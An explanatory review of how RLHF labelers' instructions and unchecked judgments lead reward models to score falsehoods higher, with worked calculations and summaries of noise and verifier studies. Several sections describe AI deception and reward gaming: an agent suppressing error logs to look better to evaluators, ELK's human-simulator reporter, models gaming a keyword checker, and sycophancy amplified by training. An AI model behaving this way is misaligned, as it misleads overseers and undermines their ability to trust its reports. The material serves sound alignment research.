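# How labelers' instructions and fact-checking shape the falsehoods a reward model learns

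## How labelers' choices train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of which answers are better. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries and later to general assistants. A developer or its contractor pays workers called labelers (also known as annotators, raters or crowdworkers) to compare, rank or rate answers. Their choices train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer to predict what labelers would choose. The developer then trains the chatbot itself, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly.

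A labeler comparing two answers to a factual question may not know which is true and may not look it up. If enough labelers pick the false answer, the reward model can score it above the true one, and a policy trained on those scores can learn to give the false answer. How much labelers' instructions and checking habits contribute to this is an empirical question.

### From a ranking to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the classic version of the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the labeling. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that labelers had written, to get a starting policy, and then had labelers rank answers from its models.

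Suppose a prompt asks whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The correct answer is no. The starting policy produces four answers: a confident yes, a flat no, a hedged no ("probably not, though accounts differ") and an abstention ("I don't know"). The labeler remembers hearing at school that the wall is visible from the Moon, does not check, and ranks the confident yes first, followed by the hedged no, the flat no and the abstention.

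A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. This ranking of four yields six pairs. The confident yes wins all three of its pairs, while the flat no wins only against the abstention. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

Each pair records which answer the labeler preferred but not why, so a preference based on facts looks the same as one based on tone. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes an early interface with an eight-point scale whose designers still reduced each rating to a binary signal for training. Lambert also stresses that the preferred answer need only be better than the alternatives shown. If all four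 answers about the wall had been false, the ranking would still have produced six pairs, each with a preferred answer.

The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Ouyang and colleagues removed its final layer, the part that picks the next word, and had it output a single number instead. They then adjusted it to make this quantity as small as possible:

```
loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K,2)) · E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]
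```

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that won the comparison and y_l the answer that lost. The reward model, with adjustable parameters θ, gives answer y to prompt x the score r_θ(x, y). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a probability. E is the average over D, the dataset of human comparisons. C(K,2) is the number of pairs in a ranking of K answers, and dividing by it stops a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Ouyang and colleagues also kept all the pairs from one ranking in a single training step, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs from different rankings together.

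The formula has no term for truth. It contains a winner, a loser and the difference between their scores.

### What a score gap means

The loss treats σ(gap) as the probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scored answer, so the gap between the two scores represents the log odds of that preference. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If 80% of labelers prefer the confident yes to the flat no, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, so the corresponding gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

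Minimising the loss gives the same number. If labelers prefer one response 80% of the time, the average loss at a gap of d is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d). This is smallest where σ(d) = 0.8, so d ≈ 1.39. Any other gap gives a higher loss because it predicts a majority smaller or larger than 80%.

| Gap between two scores | Predicted share preferring the higher-scored answer | Loss when the label agrees | Loss when the label disagrees |
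|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that labelers' own written answers averaged zero. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is true, or even good. The 80% is also rarely the result of several people judging the same pair. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, so even in training the reward model has to estimate the probability by generalising from many similar pairs, which may be alike in subject, wording or length.

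### Training the policy

Labelers take no part in the last stage. Ouyang and colleagues gave the policy about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy towards answers with higher scores. If the confident yes scores 1.39 higher than the flat no, PPO pushes the policy towards saying yes.

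The training procedure subtracts a penalty from each score, β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)), where π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the policy comes to favour an answer much more than the starting policy did, which is meant to stop it from over-exploiting the reward model's quirks. But the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, not on whether the answer is true. If the starting policy already says yes fairly often, as a model trained on web text might, the penalty does little to discourage that answer.

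Developers can then have labelers compare the new policy's answers and repeat the cycle. A labeler who checks facts gets another chance to catch the error, provided the policy still produces a true answer to compare with the false one.

### Three meanings of a learned falsehood

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so it cannot make claims, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Saying that a reward model has learned a falsehood can mean three different things.

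A reward model can score a particular false claim above the true one because labelers share a misconception, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Astrology is another example. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common human errors, counts "Libras have friendly personalities" as false because it holds only within a belief system. Labelers who believe in star signs could well prefer an answer that affirms it. A reward model that scored that answer higher would be predicting their choices correctly, which is what it is trained to do. More labels from the same people would reinforce the error, because their mistakes lean the same way and don't average out.

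A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that tends to accompany falsehood. Suppose labelers compare answers about when a small-town bridge opened. They prefer "It opened in 1911" to "around 1909, but I am not certain" without checking the date, and the bridge actually opened in 1909. No labeler held a false belief about the bridge. But from many such pairs, the reward model can learn to favor assertiveness, meaning how confidently an answer is worded, even on subjects that no labeler saw.

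Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model over-hedges partly because they told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model picked up the hedging. They did not test this by changing the instruction and retraining. If they are right, an instruction meant to promote truthfulness can teach a manner of speaking instead.

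A reward model can also fail to penalise invention. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced an answer in which "some experts" think a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, followed by a caveat that there was no hard evidence. Presumably no labeler believed this. The team suspects that the model generalised badly to false premises because few training prompts contained them. If labelers never compared an invented explanation with a plain correction, nothing in the loss lowers the invention's score.

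These causes need different fixes. Checking facts before labeling would reverse the label on the Great Wall pair. It would only weaken the learned bias toward assertive answers, because labelers could still prefer the bolder of two true answers. It would not fix the socks error until labelers saw a question of that kind.

### Why labelers can judge truthfulness but not honesty

Developers commonly say that they want honest models, but labelers may not be able to select for honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but neither property alone is enough. A chatbot that says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is honest but wrong if it internally represents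 the claim as true, and dishonest if it represents the claim as false.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model's beliefs are incorrect, and dishonesty, where the model does not convey its beliefs faithfully. Both can produce the same words. A labeler can check those words against a reference work but cannot see what the model believes. Ouyang and colleagues gave this lack of access as their reason for measuring truthfulness instead of honesty.

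Researchers can partly assess a model's honesty by questioning it repeatedly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's statement on a question with a separate estimate of its belief, and includes checks that the belief is consistent. A labeler choosing between two finished answers has no comparable evidence of what the model believes.

Labelers can't fully judge even the truthfulness of a response. *Truthful AI* points out that the people who enforce a standard will not always know what is false, and proposes targeting statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Abstentions are also hard to judge. *TruthfulQA* scores "I don't know" as truthful even where the model in some sense has the answer, so a model that replied "No comment" to everything would be perfectly truthful. The benchmark therefore measures informativeness as well.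 A labeler has to weigh truthfulness against informativeness in a single choice, and the labeling instructions should specify how.

The distinction also affects what bad labels can do. Suppose the starting policy represents the Great Wall claim as false, but the reward model scores a confident yes higher. Training then rewards the policy for asserting something it represents as false. The labelers' good-faith mistake could, in principle, make the model dishonest.

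### Where human labels enter training in 2026

Developers now combine labelers' choices with other sources of reward. For mathematics and code, they often use a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct and supplies the reward directly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives unit tests for code as an example and limits the method to tasks that are easy to verify. For open-ended work, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model grades an answer on the criteria one by one and combines the grades into a score. Rubrics extend automatic reward beyond mathematics but depend heavily on the grader. Developers can also have a model make the comparisons a labeler would have made, which is known as AI feedback.

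People are still part of the process. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a paper led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, although post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with both RLHF and AI feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. Google (2026) reports using human-preference data to train Gemini. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions vendors and experienced professionals who create training data, alongside synthetic data from the company's own models, but does not specify whether those people compare answers or write them.

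Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the published documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that developers increasingly rely on model-generated data and no longer disclose in recent documents how they collected human feedback. The most detailed public accounts of labeling are therefore mostly older, and applying them to a model released this year takes some inference.

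## What theory predicts when labelers do not check

Labelers who do not check a claim still have to choose an answer. If they choose at random, their labels weaken the training signal. If they tend to choose the false answer, they can outvote the labelers who do check, and the reward model learns to score the false answer above the true one. A short calculation, using illustrative rather than measured numbers, shows how many labelers must check to prevent this.

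### A worked example

Take the small-town bridge again. The true answer is hedged ("around 1909, but I am not certain") and the false one is fluent ("It opened in 1911"). Labelers who look up the date pick the true answer 95% of the time, since even careful people misread sources. Labelers who do not look it up pick the true answer only 30% of the time, because the false one sounds surer. If a share c of labelers checks, then:

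```
P(true answer wins) = 0.95c + 0.30(1 − c) = 0.30 + 0.65c
```

The true answer wins more than half of comparisons once c, the share of labelers who check, passes about 31%. If only 20% check, it wins 43%. The best fit to those labels gives a score difference, true minus false, of ln(0.43/0.57), or about −0.28, so the false answer gets the higher score.

Collecting more labels makes this outcome more certain. With 100 independent labels, the true answer would still win a majority by chance about one time in 15, but with 1,000 it almost never would. Asking three labelers about each pair and keeping the majority vote makes the true answer win even less often, about 40% of the time.

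The share of labelers who must check for the true answer to score higher depends mostly on how often labelers pick that answer without checking. If they picked it 45% of the time unaided, 10% of them would have to check. If they picked it 10% of the time, 47% would have to check. If they picked it more than half the time, the true answer would score higher even if nobody checked. The prediction therefore depends on whether unaided labelers pick the true answer less than half the time on the pairs in question, which experiments can measure.

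An average checking rate can also hide questions on which false answers usually win. Suppose half the questions are easy to look up and 90% of labelers check them, while the other half are hard and only 10% do. Overall, labelers check half the time, well above the threshold, but the true answer wins 88.5% of the easy comparisons and only 36.5% of the hard ones. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of question will score false answers higher on the hard ones.

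### How training enlarges a small gap

If the policy simply copied the labelers in the bridge example, it would give the true date 43% of the time. Training can push it much further. The best possible trade-off between a high score and the penalty for leaving the starting policy has a known solution:

```
π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )
```

With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the true one by exp(gap/β). For a gap of −0.28 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.06. A model that was right 80% of the time before training had odds of 4 to 1. Training lowers those odds to about 0.24 to 1, so the model is then right about 19% of the time.

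| Labelers who check | Comparisons the true answer wins | Score gap | How often the model is right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 36.5% | −0.55 | 2% |
| 20% | 43% | −0.28 | 19% |
| 30% | 49.5% | −0.02 | 77% |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 98% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.51 | over 99% |

Doubling the checking rate from 20% to 40% takes the model from mostly wrong to almost always right. A larger β limits the damage from bad labels, but the model also learns less from good ones. With β = 1, it would still be right 75% of the time at a 20% checking rate, but its accuracy would rise only from 80% to 84% at a 40% rate.

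The result also depends on how accurate the starting policy is. At a checking rate of 20% and β = 0.1, a model that was right 99.9% of the time before training would still be right 98% of the time, while one that was right half the time would fall to 6%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy means telling users what they already believe or want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. For any yes-or-no property of an answer, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, training changes how often the property appears by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it appears in the starting policy's answers. If the starting policy almost never agrees with a particular mistake, training therefore does little to increase that agreement.

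Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to labelers. The gap depends on the log odds that labelers prefer agreement to correction, averaged over pairs that contain one answer of each kind. Labelers can therefore prefer the agreeable answer in most pairs without producing a sycophantic reward, if they strongly prefer the correction in a few.

To test the amplification step, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the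 rest. This supports the claim that optimisation amplifies whatever leaning the reward model already has. The experiment began with finished reward models, so it does not show where that leaning came from.

The mathematics also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them and an optimiser that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these conditions. Training moves towards the 19% in the example but will not reach it if the developer stops early.

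### Random errors and systematic errors

Random error, by contrast, weakens the preference for the true answer, but would have to flip more than half the labels to reverse it. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer the true answer, and accidents then flip a random 20% of all labels. The true answer keeps four fifths of its 80% and gains a fifth of the other 20%, for a total of 68%. The score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but stays positive.

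Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suppose that a labeler's choices depend partly on a passing state, such as distress after hours of unpleasant material. The reward model then learns an average over labelers' states. If those states vary independently around a stable judgment, their effects fade as the data grows. If the states persistently push judgments one way, the effect survives averaging, even when the labelers work independently. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. The same reasoning would apply to labelers who are all in a hurry.

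Researchers have tested the effect of random labeling errors many times, usually by corrupting good labels on purpose. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on them. Accuracy fell little until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90% of their peak accuracy, and the worst kept 79%. As the arithmetic implies, the noise moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50% instead of reversing them.

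*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline. A reward model picked the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test, 80% of the time when a quarter of its training labels were arbitrary and 76% of the time when half were. Its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, only when every label was random.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how noise in the preference labels affects the trained policy. They took a large reward model's judgments as correct, corrupted a share of them, and trained a smaller model on the result using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The win rate was how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting policy. Below 30% noise, ten extra percentage points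 of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model won more than half its comparisons. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy generally did not help.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise and found that the rate mattered but the kind did not. Labels flipped at a fixed rate in the first and more often when two answers were close in quality in the second, while the third added random error to each answer's score. None of these favours a particular sort of answer, and in all of them the better answer is still more likely to win any given pair. Their finding therefore can't be assumed to hold for labelers who favour fluent falsehoods. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to real labeling by letting the chance of a flip depend on the pair, and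 proposes estimating that chance from features of the text.

The most direct comparison of random with systematic error comes from training with verifiers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on arithmetic problems, deliberately adding errors to a perfect checker. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the models' final performance. A systematic error, rejecting correct answers written in a particular format, had much the same effect because the models learned to avoid that format.

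Accepting certain wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted any number close to the right one, it passed nearly all wrong answers by about the 50th training step, and progress stalled. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write something resembling code with a made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The overall error rate did not predict how bad the harm would be, since one pattern of errors led to collapse while a variant with a strictly higher error rate led only to a plateau.

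A checker that passes near misses somewhat resembles a labeler who passes plausible answers, and a policy can probably reproduce a confident tone about as easily as a keyword. But these were yes-or-no rewards on sums, not human comparisons of prose. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. It describes the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere. It adds that, with a fixed training budget and a penalty for leaving the starting policy, random error not only delays learning but also lowers final performance, by an amount that depends strongly on the model.

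### When the labeler sees only part of what happened

The bridge example assumed that labelers lean towards the false answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows that misleading behavior can emerge when labelers have incomplete information, even if they reason sensibly.

In their model, an AI agent carries out a task and a sequence of events s takes place. The labeler sees only an observation, o(s), such as a log file. From it the labeler forms a belief B(s′|o), a probability for each sequence of events that might lie behind the observation. The true value of a sequence is its return, G(s). The labeler prefers whichever observation has the higher expected return under this belief. If the developer trains a reward model as though the labeler had seen everything, it learns this instead of G:

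```
G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)
```

The policy then learns to bring about events that look good. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a sequence as max(0, G_obs − G), the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the underestimation error as max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults a policy can have relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it raises the average overestimation error and looks better to the labeler. It shows *overjustification* if it lowers the average underestimation error but also lowers the true return, which amounts to giving up too much return to prove that it did good work. Neither definition requires any intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what the labeler sees, any policy that looks best without being best must show at least one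 of these faults relative to a truly optimal policy that does not look best.

In their main example, the agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can suppress error messages, but if it hides a failure this way, it loses a further r points because the labeler dislikes concealment.

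Suppose the log confirms the drivers and does not mention CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1 point, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −4 − r. A labeler who gives the hidden failure a probability of p_H values the log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). A log that openly shows the failure is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks better whenever:

```
p_H < 5 / (5 + r)
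```

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%, so a labeler who is 80% sure that a log with no error message hides a failure will still prefer that log to an accurate error message.

If r = 1, CUDA has an even chance of installing successfully, and the labeler considers the two explanations of a quiet log equally likely, then honest logging is worth 3.5 points on average, and the labeler values it correctly. Suppressing errors is worth 3 points on average but appears to the labeler to be worth 4.5, so training selects suppression. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example, the agent switched behavior exactly where the formula predicted.

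A sufficiently suspicious labeler removes the incentive to hide failures here, but suspicion causes other problems. In another of their examples, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for it. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed output, which the labeler dislikes reading. A labeler who doubts that silence means success pushes the agent towards detailed output, a case of overjustification. A labeler who believes that silence means success lets the agent skip the NumPy installation. With an even chance of success and a one-point penalty for detailed output, the agent switches from detailed output to skipping the installation when the labeler's trust reaches 30%. Either way, the agent doesn't do what the labeler would actually want, which is to install the package quietly.

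An unchecked answer resembles that log. An invented figure hides the lack of a source, much as the suppressed message hides a failure, and an answer padded with needless citations is like the detailed output. The labeler could look the figure up, but a labeler who never looks is in the same position as one who can't. Lang and colleagues similarly note that an evaluator who does not fully observe or understand the situation may not notice when an AI is lying, and they cite experiments by Wen and others as evidence that deceptive behavior can emerge when evaluators have limited time.

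### What remains unknown when the labeler's beliefs are known

A developer who knew exactly what labelers believed could correct for some of this, but not always all of it. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labels depend only on the average value of the two cases, weighted by the labeler's belief. If the labeler thinks the cases are equally likely, valuing both at 11 leads to the same labels as valuing the honest success at 1 and the one with errors suppressed at 21. An agent trained on the second set of values would get more reward for suppressing errors, and no number of further comparisons could reveal the mistake.

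Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of all the changes to G that some reward function could produce but that would not affect any expected return the labeler computes. Its size depends on the task, and in the NumPy example it is zero, so the labels are enough to recover the true values. In simulations, accounting for the labeler's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four cases where standard training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's estimate of the labeler's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

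These results describe an idealised labeler, who computes expected returns, chooses according to the same logistic rule as the reward model and never changes state. Lang and colleagues concede that people do not reason like this, but argue that problems in practice could be at least as bad. Their model also assumes that the labeler does not know how the agent behaves in general. A labeler who knew the policy exactly and updated perfectly on the evidence would give the agent no incentive to mislead, but nobody labeling chatbot answers knows the policy that well.

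Labelers' beliefs can also change. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that priming people with different ideas of how capable an agent was changed their preferences. They also proved, for a simplified setting with noiseless preferences, that a mistaken belief of size δ about one action in one situation lowers the trained policy's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. They studied what labelers think the agent will be able to do, not what they think it has done, but the experiment suggests that what a developer tells labelers about a model could affect their choices.

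### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeler

A model may also have information that the people who label its answers lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask whether human labels can train such a model to report that information. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, in a way that no one watching the footage could detect, but the AI's prediction would have to take the tampering into account. The developers add a component, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on answers that people have labeled.

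Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts what the model represents about the world into an answer. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the answer. If people label only cases that they understand correctly, the two reporters give identical answers throughout training and so have identical loss. Their answers differ only later, in cases where people would be fooled.

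If people make mistakes, the simulator and the translator no longer tie. The simulator achieves a lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes, while the translator is penalized for being right. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the argument to chatbots: even if the labeled answers contain no errors, training on them does not favor a language model that tells the truth over one that tells people what they think is true. In the bridge example, with a checking rate of 20%, scoring the false date higher fits the labels better than scoring the true date higher.

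One reply is that a model may generalise from questions people can check to questions they can't. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the model already understands the situation and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way for it to answer. But they object that nothing guarantees it. They reject any training method once they can describe a coherent case in which it fails, because they want methods that would still work for far more capable systems. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is.

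In the earlier split between easy and hard questions, suppose a reward model could learn only a single preference for or against true answers and had to apply it to every question. True answers win 62.5% of all comparisons because of the good labels on easy questions, so the model would score them higher even on the hard questions, where most labelers choose wrongly. But a reward model that distinguishes the questions labelers check from those they don't fits the labels better, with an average loss of 0.51 rather than 0.66. Whether a real reward model finds that better fit depends on its training data and on what it can detect about a question, which this arithmetic doesn't cover.

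Another reply is to supply labels from someone who knows more. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. The equivalent in ordinary labeling is a question that has a known answer but that most labelers get wrong, which would penalise a model for imitating the average labeler. One objection is that the model might then imitate a better-informed person instead of reporting the information it has. This would hardly matter for the opening date of a bridge, since a person who has consulted the records will usually believe the right date. It would matter more for claims that nobody available can verify.

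Christiano and colleagues' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later ran a contest for further ideas. *ELK prize results* includes, among the honorable mentions, a proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. A human simulator will give the same answers whether the diamond is safe or gone, if the camera shows the same picture in both cases.

Christiano and colleagues regard labelers' mistakes as the more manageable part of the problem. A training method that already favored the direct translator could tolerate a few errors, and the fewer labels it needed, the higher the error rate it could tolerate. A method that needed 10,000 labels could tolerate any rate well below one in 10,000. In the bridge example, though, 57% of the labels are wrong. Among other things, they suggest penalizing an answer only when the labeler is confident that it is worse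 than an alternative, and having an AI critic point out ways the labeler might be mistaken. If everyone who had not looked up the bridge's date declined to choose, the true answer would win 95% of the remaining comparisons. But this depends on labelers recognizing that they don't know the answer, and a fluent answer can make that harder.

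## What published instructions tell labelers about truth

The bridge example assumed that a labeler who has looked up the date nearly always picks the true answer. Whether they do depends on the labeling instructions, the written rules for what counts as a better answer. If the developer ranks another quality above truth, a labeler may have to prefer an answer they know is false.

### InstructGPT's two orders of priority

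Ouyang and colleagues had labelers judge InstructGPT's answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, the team explained, "this is what we really care about".

The team put helpfulness first during training mainly to avoid hard decisions about refusals, because risks differ between applications and a model that learned to refuse harmful requests might also refuse innocent ones. These reasons apply better to harmful requests than to wrong dates, which a model can correct without refusing the request.

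The instructions changed over the course of the project. The InstructGPT paper includes an excerpt from the final evaluation instructions, but it describes the order of priorities used in training without quoting the wording. The excerpt defines a truthful answer as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user", and gives examples. A summary should not contain details missing from the original text. An answer should not make clearly false claims, such as that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. If a user asks why Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise, not reply that the matter is unclear. InstructGPT failed to correct a false premise when it explained why people eat socks after meditating.

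For most tasks in the final evaluation, labelers had to rate the more truthful and harmless answer higher. The more helpful answer won only if it met three conditions:

- it was much more helpful than the other answer;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task did not belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two answers were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers were to give a lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them. That question works well for labelers who know the facts, but a labeler who doesn't know that an answer is false may well prefer it, and the excerpt contains no instruction to look anything up.

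### One pair of answers under both orders

Suppose a user wants a short text about the town's bridge for a school display. Answer A is lively and ready to print, but it includes a deadly flood that never happened. Answer B is two dry, accurate sentences, and the user would have to write most of the display. The labeler has checked both answers and knows the flood is invented.

A labeler who puts helpfulness first picks A because it does the job. Under the final evaluation's rules, the same labeler picks B. A is much more helpful and the stakes are low, but the exception doesn't apply because inventing a disaster is more than a slight lapse in truthfulness. The label changes even though the answers, the facts and the labeler's knowledge are the same.

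The result changes again if A's only error is giving the opening year as 1911 instead of 1909. A labeler could call that a slight lapse, and A would then win under both orders. But if the user needed the text for a legal claim about the bridge, B would win in the final evaluation because of the exception for high-stakes domains.

| Answer A's error and the task | Helpfulness first (training) | Truthfulness and harmlessness first (final evaluation) |
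|---|---|---|
| Invented flood, school display | A | B |
| Date wrong by two years, school display | A | A |
| Date wrong by two years, legal claim | A | B |

The instructions affect how much fact-checking helps. In the earlier calculation, labelers who checked picked the true answer 95% of the time, and about 31% of labelers had to check for that answer to score higher. If the instructions led checkers to pick it only 70% of the time, half of all labelers would have to check. If checkers picked it less than half the time, the true answer would score lower even if everyone checked.

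A false answer is arguably unhelpful, since a story about a flood that never happened does not help the school that prints it. If labelers took that view, the two orders would conflict less often. Ouyang and colleagues defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task. Their examples concern clear writing, understanding the question and avoiding rambling, but not accuracy, so labelers could have read the training instructions either way. InstructGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3 on some tests, so putting helpfulness first did not rule out improvement.

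### Helpfulness as a personal preference

In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) took part of the text from InstructGPT's public guidelines but avoided the conflict by asking labelers only which of two responses was more helpful, meaning "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Labelers marked their choice on a scale from 1 to 8, which has no neutral midpoint.

Lambert listed several faults to look for, including responses that promise to do the task without doing it, turn into an imagined conversation between a human and an AI, or break off mid-word. The list does not include factual errors, and the word "accuracy" does not appear in the instructions.

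Labelers who were unfamiliar with a topic could do "some light research" or skip the task. Lambert's example is a prompt for a conversation between Harry Potter and Hermione, given to someone who has never heard of them. But a labeler who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon probably feels familiar with the topic, and so would do neither. If most labelers skip a subject, the reward model has few pairs from which to learn about it.

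Lambert's definition also changes what counts as a labeling error. A labeler who prefers the false answer "It opened in 1911" to the hedged but correct one has followed the instructions, because the label accurately records which answer that person found useful. An auditor who found that the answer was false still couldn't call the label an error.

### Asking for fact-checks without expecting them

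In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic also left it mostly to crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They hoped that data from a diverse crowd would work as well as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

In "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant" (2022), Anthropic's researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The researchers presume that this is why their models became somewhat more honest. But they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with dead web links, which the researchers say are probably among the easiest falsehoods to expose.

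A separate page of advanced instructions was stricter. It described making up facts, websites and statistics as the model's most common bad behavior. Workers were asked to fact-check specific claims and to be very careful not to reward a false one. In one example, about introducing a new dog to a cat, the bad answers included a link to a website, an invented statistic that 70% of owners with several pets have problems, and advice supposedly from the model's son Cody, "the real expert".

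Bai and colleagues thus asked workers to check facts but did not expect them to do so. The way workers were paid may have contributed to the lack of checking. Among the workers the team used regularly, those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons. They were paid per task, which the team noted encouraged quicker conversations. The team chose workers for the quality and variety of their writing, not the accuracy of their labels. It found that gold items, test items with a known right label, did not adapt easily to open-ended conversations, so it had no direct measure of how often workers checked anything. The dead links suggest that they often did not, though the team gave no count.

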